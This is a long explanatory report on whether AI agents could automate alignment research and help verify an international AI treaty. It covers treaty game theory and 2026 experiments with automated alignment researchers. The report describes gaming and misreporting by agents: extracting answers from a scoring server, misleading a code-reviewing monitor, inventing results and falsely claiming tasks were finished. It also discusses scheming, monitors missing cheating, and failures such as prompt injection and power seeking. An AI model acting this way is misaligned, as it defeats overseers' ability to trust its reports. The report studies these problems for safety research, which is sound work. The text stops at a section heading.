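# Whether advanced AI could automate alignment research and make international verification possible

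## The argument and what it assumes

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Failures become more dangerous as systems become more powerful. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. If superintelligent agents began to ignore instructions, resist shutdown or gather resources without permission, people might have no way to stop them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, describes the alignment problem as getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligence without losing control in that way, while many actors have reasons to build faster than one another.

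There are few human alignment researchers, and they work slowly, so some developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might also be able to monitor compliance with an international agreement on AI. That would make possible a treaty that states would now find hard to police.

### What an agreement would limit, and how anyone would know

Such a treaty would apply to frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Companies train these systems on specialised chips, usually in very large data centres. The word "compute" refers both to the chips and to the calculations they perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt, has reviewed ways of checking limits on compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats training compute as a useful though imperfect stand-in for how capable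 a model will be. Chips are also physical objects, and their supply chain depends heavily on a few companies such as TSMC and ASML.

Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping an agreement, using evidence the other parties can accept. Monitoring is the continuous collection of that evidence. Verification requires more tools when violations are easier to hide. Ben Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts parents, who can usually see whether a child is brushing its teeth, with governments, which had to build many tools to control nuclear arms. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes one such tool. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

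MIRI considers three things that states might have to verify about AI: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and what the resulting models can do. Most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so a government that claims to be only running models needs a way to show this.

### Why a state might want one

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is motivated mainly by the fear of misalignment. It argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. It says a halt would also help against geopolitical destabilisation, mass unemployment and misuse, so a government that does not worry about losing control of AI could still have reasons to sign.

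Those are reasons to want everybody to slow down, but whether a single state gains by slowing down depends on its rival. In Carlsmith's simple model of the choice, if country A builds superintelligence and country B does not, humanity dies out with probability 50%, and if humanity survives, A shapes the world order. If B builds it first, the risk is 60% and B shapes the order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10% and the order lies somewhere between the two. When B is rushing, A does better to rush as well, because winning the race lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives A the order it prefers.

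When B holds back, A may do better by holding back too. If extinction is worth 0 to A, A's preferred order is worth 1, and the compromise order is worth *m*, then rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*. A should therefore hold back whenever *m* is above about 0.56.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. A state in a stag hunt needs to know what its rival is doing, and verification can provide that information. But the model also assumes that states believe the danger is real, which verification cannot ensure. As Carlsmith concedes, a government that puts the extinction risk at zero will rush whatever its rival does.

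### The six premises

The argument for an AI that both solves alignment and polices a treaty needs six premises:

1. An AI can do alignment research well, at or above the level of the best human experts.
2. Verification needs no harder abilities than that research does.
3. Such an AI arrives before AI systems that people cannot control.
4. People can tell that it is trustworthy.
5. Rival states accept its findings.
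6. There is time to act on those findings.

The argument needs all six premises to hold, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. They are not independent, though, and evidence for one can also support another.

On premise 1, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses the researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that meets the required standard. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humans would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. This claim is only about ability. People would still have to get the AI to do the research safely,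 and experiments with automated researchers are relevant to how far they can.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "harder" covers. Sifting logs and power readings is intellectual work that a capable AI researcher could plausibly do. But counting chips in a foreign data centre requires somebody to let the inspector in, however intelligent the AI is. If verification is much easier than alignment research, premise 1 is stronger than the treaty needs, because an AI might be fit to verify the treaty long before it is fit to solve alignment. That would make premise 3 easier to meet.

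Small differences in the pace of progress could decide the order of arrival in premise 3. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a small boost to one application could make a protective ability arrive before the dangerous one it counters. The dangerous ability could also arrive first. A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested that research into raising AI capability may be easier to automate than alignment research, because revenue and similar measures show whether a system has become more capable, while judging whether it is aligned depends on fallible humans.

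Premises 4 and 5 both require trust, but from different people. Premise 4 requires it from those who build and use the AI, who have to worry about scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that even AIs doing the research without scheming could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because so many alignment tasks are hard to supervise. Premise 5 also requires trust from a foreign government that may have had no part in building the system and that has secrets to protect. Better inspection makes those secrets harder to protect. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, better AI analysis detects more but also allows more inferences about matters outside the inspection.

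Premise 6 depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a rival's breakout begins and before it becomes decisive. A breakout is a secret or open move past the agreed limits. Even a correct finding is useless if it comes after the window has closed.

### Carlsmith's security factors and the two feedback loops

Carlsmith's framework connects the two halves of the argument. In it, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Whether a civilisation manages this depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and it widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability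 restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it.

His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that helps them find it (risk evaluation). They must also be able to stop until they have melted the slime ahead (capability restraint), because otherwise a better lamp would not help them.

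In his March 2025 essay "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith asks what happens to these factors once AI systems do much of the work. He describes two feedback loops. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI labour goes into building still more capable AI. In the AI safety feedback loop, people with safe access to more capable AI use its labour to get better at handling advanced AI. He proposes using the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. In the follow-up essay, he describes the frightening case as one in which AI labour accelerates capabilities while progress on safety still depends on slow and scarce human labour.

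Automated alignment research corresponds to "outpace" because it widens the safety range. Verification corresponds to "restrain" because states are more likely to hold back if they can see that others are doing the same. The loops also draw on the same chips and staff, so companies and governments partly decide the balance between them.

Carlsmith places his hopes in what he calls a "sweet spot": a stretch of development in which AI systems are capable enough to be radically useful for safety but could not take over the world given the countermeasures in place. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that this stretch exists and that people make use of it before they pass it. He thinks slowing down is especially important then. This creates a circularity, because AI labour might help to secure a pause but might also need a pause to have enough time to be useful. Small amounts of early restraint could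 ease this problem, as could tools that don't require very advanced AI.

### Three claims about what AI could contribute

People who say that AI could make verification possible may mean that it could do the inspecting, speed up the invention of inspection tools, or get states to agree. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The most ambitious role for AI is to carry out the inspections itself. Forethought's list of promising applications includes AI arms inspectors that states could trust not to leak sensitive information. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a more detailed design, in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of one side's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both sides on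 its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the data is deleted from its servers. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions may need very high reliability. This role depends on all six premises, especially premise 5.

A rival state needs to trust the AI less if the AI invents verification tools. For example, the delays in signals between a chip and several servers give the chip's approximate location. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a present-day chip and use it to fake the location. An AI might help design a chip that resists this attack. The rival state could then take the chip apart and test it, without having to believe anything the AI reported. A scheming AI might hide a flaw in the design, so premise 4 still matters. Premise 6 becomes harder to meet,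 because factories have to make the new hardware and somebody has to install it.

Getting states to agree is a separate task. In another of Forethought's sketches, AI delegates for each party negotiate through a neutral mediator, which hears private information and searches for terms that all sides would accept. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist today. *Treaty-Following AI* considers AI agents that obey the text of a treaty, and suggests that they could make otherwise unfeasible agreements on advanced AI possible. All of this assumes that governments want a deal. Carlsmith observes that if political will is the main thing missing, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would help.

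### Two quick objections

One objection accepts premise 1 but uses it to argue against a treaty, on the grounds that if an AI can solve alignment, we should let it, and once superintelligence is safe to build, nobody needs a treaty against building it. This objection disputes a seventh, usually unstated premise that an agreement is still worth having after alignment research succeeds.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a solution reduces the danger only from developers who use it. Carlsmith stresses that developers have different safety ranges, and that a cautious developer may coexist with an incautious one. If the safe method is slower or reduces performance, a rival in a hurry may skip it. A solution also wouldn't settle who holds power. Alignment makes an AI do what its developers and users intend, so a country that fears a rival's intentions might worry more about that rival's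 superintelligence if it is obedient than if it is unreliable.

An AI that can do alignment research would still need time to produce results. Carlsmith points out that the amount of time available matters even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work.

The objection still has some merit. If the solution turned out to be public, cheap and harmless to performance, most developers would probably adopt it without a treaty, and the only remaining reason for an agreement would be the question of power. A state with a long lead might also impose restraint on everyone else by itself. This is one of Carlsmith's central worries about capability restraint, because it would concentrate power in one country or coalition.

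The other objection, to premises 4 and 5, is that people who do not trust an AI to do alignment research have no reason to trust it to inspect a rival's data centres. But inspection may be narrower and easier to check. If a data centre keeps logs of what its chips did, inspectors can re-run a sample of that work on hardware both sides trust and compare the results. An AI that misreported the comparison would risk discovery by anyone who repeated it. Some alignment research has no such test, and people can evaluate it only by thinking hard about it. Carlsmith says he worries less about evaluation failures in many other safety applications, such as developing better on-chip mechanisms for monitoring compute.

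That example concerns building a tool, which engineers can take their time testing, but judging a hostile government is harder. Forethought notes that the technical requirements are substantially higher when the institution being examined manipulates the data it hands over. Carlsmith expects scheming to threaten these other applications in broadly similar ways, although an AI would have more trouble getting away with sabotage where humans can better check its work. People can check an inspector's accusation by looking at the evidence behind it, but they have no equally direct way to check a report that nothing is wrong.

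## How alignment research is being automated and what the experiments found

In a research project, someone chooses a question, proposes a method, runs it, scores the result, and interprets it before deciding what to do next. In 2026 several groups gave parts of this process to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code and act on the output for hours or days with little human input. The agents did well at proposing and running methods when people had already decided how to score the results. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose good questions or interpret ambiguous results.

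The plan goes back to July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at very large scale. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote one of the 2026 experiments.

### Proposing and running methods against a fixed score

The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a present-day stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model trains a strong one, and researchers test whether the strong model ends up better than its teacher. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

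The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. A strong model that reaches 70% after learning from the teacher has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct answers and returned a score.

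Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Some of their methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the examples its teacher had labeled with the most confidence, then on all the examples in smaller steps.

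The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance. The researchers acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect let the agents tune their methods to the test set. Transfer to other tasks is a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that their simple set-up was to blame, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data.

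*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to ten kinds of misbehaviour that a deployed model could plausibly show.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
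| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal at the expense of what the user wants |
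| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Other agents had already surveyed the literature. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Before each training run, a separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

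Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. An ordinary average would have given it about 0.33. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

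Scores rose on all ten failures. Each failure also had a harder test, a benchmark the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Petri, an automated auditor that draws a model into adversarial conversations, also found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-relevant training, and the agent was optimising against the same kind of audit used for the final score. The result is therefore limited to those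 ten failures, and Chen and colleagues say it does not directly apply to alignment overall.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times to score it.

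The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of them, though, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The comparison was uneven, and the paper does not treat it as a direct contest. Agents could see how their methods scored and try again, while each researcher submitted one proposal and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and even if all of them were equally good, random variation would make one look better than the rest. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have produced better ideas. Chen and colleagues take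 the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

The humans in Wen and colleagues' study could iterate, but they were two people tuning four existing methods. Neither experiment shows how well an expert team would do with the same tools and number of attempts as the agents.

### Choosing what to work on

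Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from one human idea each. These runs performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents picked their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

Human ideas were still useful, because every run began with the same survey of human research and the agents relied on it heavily. Against sycophancy, 98% of their methods retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from 2023. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour the better of two responses. When the researchers made two agents keep only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents' winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

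Human direction was more useful in Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment. They gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The hints seem to have helped by adding variety, since detailed ideas that Claude generated in advance made the results worse. Human direction within a well-defined task may be becoming less useful as models improve, but two experiments on different problems aren't enough to establish that.

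In Wen and colleagues' work, people picked the problem, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, and threw out entries that relied on cheating. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, understated this contribution when it described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role a human had played. Chen and colleagues' agents also depended on people to decide which ten failures mattered and to find several sound tests for each. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods did not generalise.

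In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could build such tests themselves. They asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. It had to decide what to measure, find source material, write the tasks and supply working solutions. An agent can always make a test harder by making it impossible, so AI judges checked each version and rejected the flawed ones, including some whose files leaked the answers.

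Claude Opus 5, which took no part in building the tests, scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent designed alone. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a human had given the agent a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 when a human had written a detailed specification and selected the sources. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed specification lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4. The evidence is thin because each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent working alone made one attempt, on a topic it chose itself. None of the benchmarks measured alignment. Still, the agent could carry out the whole process alone, though the test it produced was too easy to be useful, and detailed human instructions helped more than a one-sentence brief.

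### Keeping the score honest

An agent can also raise a fixed score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. One of Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

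Chen and colleagues designed their experiment with this in mind and gave the agents no access to the unseen benchmark. They then had an AI monitor read all 1,601 runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 runs the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a run with cheating.

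The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and it is hard to say how much the monitor missed. Li and colleagues built a test called HackBench to measure how well AI monitors find cheating in long research logs. It contains 169 logs from 13 machine-learning tasks, including one adapted from Wen and colleagues' problem. The agent cheated on its own in 41 of the logs. For the other 128, the researchers used a model to insert a cheat into a real log and adjust the later output to match. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a cheat.

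The monitor has to identify the exact commands that cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used for their monitor, scored 52.5 and found about 55% of the cheating commands in an average log.

These figures do not give a miss rate for Chen and colleagues' monitor, which read each log in pieces and only had to decide whether a run contained cheating. That is easier than locating the command. HackBench also includes only logs that contain cheating, so it cannot measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. But current monitors clearly miss some cheating, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

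### Interpreting results when nobody has fixed the score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no fixed score. The team obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain type of model has changed. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a publishable paper on each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

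They rejected both, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. There is other evidence that agents are good at this step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later.

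The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and resembled those the original researchers had started with. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when the results were disappointing, they took the failures as conclusive and settled for something duller. In the personas project, the agent had planned up to two days of exploration but stopped after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

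Each of the two agents could ask a copy of itself to review its draft. In about fifteen rounds of review, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to try a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

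A run on the data-change question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the main runs. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results several times, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are a fair guide to mid-2026 agents but a poor basis for predicting what later agents will do.

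Even so, the contrast with Chen and colleagues is informative, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents in both studies. In Chen and colleagues' study, it had a score to raise and a leaderboard to consult, and it improved on every failure it worked on. Kirgis and colleagues gave it a question and a general idea of what a good paper looks like, and it could not tell a bad idea from one that needed a better experiment. The studies differed in more than the score. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt afresh with a file of notes, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked through one long project and lost track of their instructions as the software condensed the record of their work. Better tools might close some of the gap, but Kirgis and colleagues had already revised their set-up to encourage more exploration, and the agents still stopped early.

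### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI developers have their own figures, which cover far more work than these experiments and are much harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the target plausible in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

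By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work in its research organisation. This ratio measures how long the agents run and is weak evidence of what they achieve. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

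Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated this share at 26%, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to The Decoder, the company also tested a model's research judgement on 129 cases in which a human researcher had taken a detour, and the model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. Because the test included only cases where the human had gone astray, it does not show how the model's judgement compares with a researcher's in general.

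The two companies' headline measures are not comparable, because one describes the kind of task a system can do and the other a share of the work. Neither separates alignment research from work that makes models more capable, and outsiders can do little to test them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's earlier evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from the kind of survey the company had used. The figures are still useful evidence of the direction of change, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to publicise how often people have to step in.

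### Which alignment work agents have automated

Agents can now do most of the work of reducing a known alignment failure, if people have chosen the failure and built several good tests for it. For small models, this already costs little. Developers could use agents to fix familiar problems faster and free their researchers for harder ones.

Premise 1 requires more than that. No benchmark exists for a failure that first appears in a more capable model, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would then have nothing to optimise. They also treat two research problems as separate: how to supervise AI in tasks that people cannot judge, and how to find out what a model knows but does not report. Those problems bear most directly on superintelligence, and no experiment described here has shown an agent making progress on them without a score that people had defined in advance. Bowkis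 and colleagues argue that these are also the problems where human reviewers are most likely to miss an agent's mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers chose the weak-to-strong problem because Anthropic hopes that better methods could train agents to judge work that has no simple score. If an AI could judge research reliably, agents could train on open-ended work using its scores. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection, which hints that judging research may be easier than producing it. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised a good one.

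## Whether people could tell that an AI's alignment research is correct

Developers who automate alignment research will at some point deploy a system because the research indicates that it is safe. If the research is wrong and nobody notices, they will confidently deploy a dangerous system. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute described how this could happen without any scheming.

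### What the research has to produce

The plan starts with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations. Developers first confirm that these agents are not scheming, then use them to help build a safety case for the next, more capable generation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each generation takes over more of the research on its successor, and once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility to them. The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, Agent N will be able to do the research needed to align Agent N+1.

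Each round has to end in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify deployment, it has to show low risk and be calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that if assessors gave many systems a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them would be scheming. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A mistake early in the chain can therefore affect everything after it.

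Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside two other ways in which the plan could fail. The first agents might already be scheming and sabotage the work, or people and agents together might find no way to align the next system, in which case they would at least know that they had failed.

### Why researchers measure stand-ins for safety

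Nobody can safely run the most important test of a powerful AI, which is to give it a real chance to seize control and see whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the model. They also study "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a stand-in reveals about a more capable system in the real world.

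Suppose agents find a training method that removes deception from twenty model organisms. Even if every experiment is sound and every number correct, the conclusion that the method would also work on Agent N+1 depends on whether deception would arise in Agent N+1 for the same reasons as in the model organisms, which the experiments did not test.

Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. It is fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even though they struggle to write down a rule for doing so. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. If developers train an agent on human ratings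 of such a task, the agent also learns the raters' mistakes.

Other sciences have made progress despite flawed judgement. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that an aether carried light waves, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could safely be wrong for decades because they could keep testing. In alignment, however, researchers may discover that an assessment was too optimistic by deploying a misaligned system.

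This part of the argument is strongest for systems so powerful that one failure would be irreversible. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, and the paper accepts that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning. It is uncertain whether methods that work on current models will keep working once models are better than people at the tasks in question.

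### Why AI errors could be harder to spot

Human alignment research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that automating the research would make them harder to find, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. The mistakes that survive training will tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A reviewer who is used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name.

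Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully. Later, their arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow. Errors would spread further once agents design the measures of success as well as optimise for them, because every study that used a flawed measure would have the same flaw.

There is some evidence that agents produce work that only looks finished. The paper cites the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The conditions were extreme, and somebody caught the cheating. The paper gives reasons to think reviewers would miss more errors in an agent's research than in comparable human research, but doesn't measure this directly.

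### Ten checks and one blind spot

The remaining difficulty arises when someone combines many results into one assessment. Suppose a system has a dangerous flaw, and ten checks each have a 30% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten checks have the same blind spot, perhaps because they rely on the same false assumption, and that they all miss the flaw if so. The chance that nobody finds it becomes

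0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.1,

or about 10%, which is roughly 17,000 times higher. Ten more checks of the same kind would barely change this figure, because they reduce only the part that was already tiny. One further check that also misses 30% of flaws, but does not share the blind spot, would cut the figure to about 3%.

Whether the checks are independent or share a blind spot affects what an assessor should believe. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the system was scheming before the checks, the checks never raise false alarms, and all ten find no scheming. An assessor who assumes the checks are independent will conclude that the chance of scheming is now about 1.5 in a million, while one who allows for the blind spot will put it at about 2.4%. The estimates can differ this much even if all ten reports accurately describe what the checks found.

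In the paper's example, Agent N writes ten research papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Overlaps like this can come from the agents, which share weights and training data, from the biases of human reviewers, or from methods that a whole field uses. Some overlaps are easy to see, but others may not exist until a system changes. For example, if Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had treated this as impossible would be undermined at the same time. People could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

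Two 2026 papers measured how much AI reviewers' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label the same items and used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On about half of these items, the judges answered "contradiction" when another label was correct.

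*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much information as 3.51 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore helps a little, but much of the correlation remains. Ignoring this correlation also distorts conclusions. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison once did so 52% of the time.

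The judges in these papers labelled items and compared answers, which is far simpler than reviewing alignment research. An average correlation also doesn't give the probability of a complete blind spot, so the 10% in the example above remains an assumption. Still, anyone who counts agreement among AI reviewers as independent confirmation is probably overstating the evidence.

### Empirical and conceptual research

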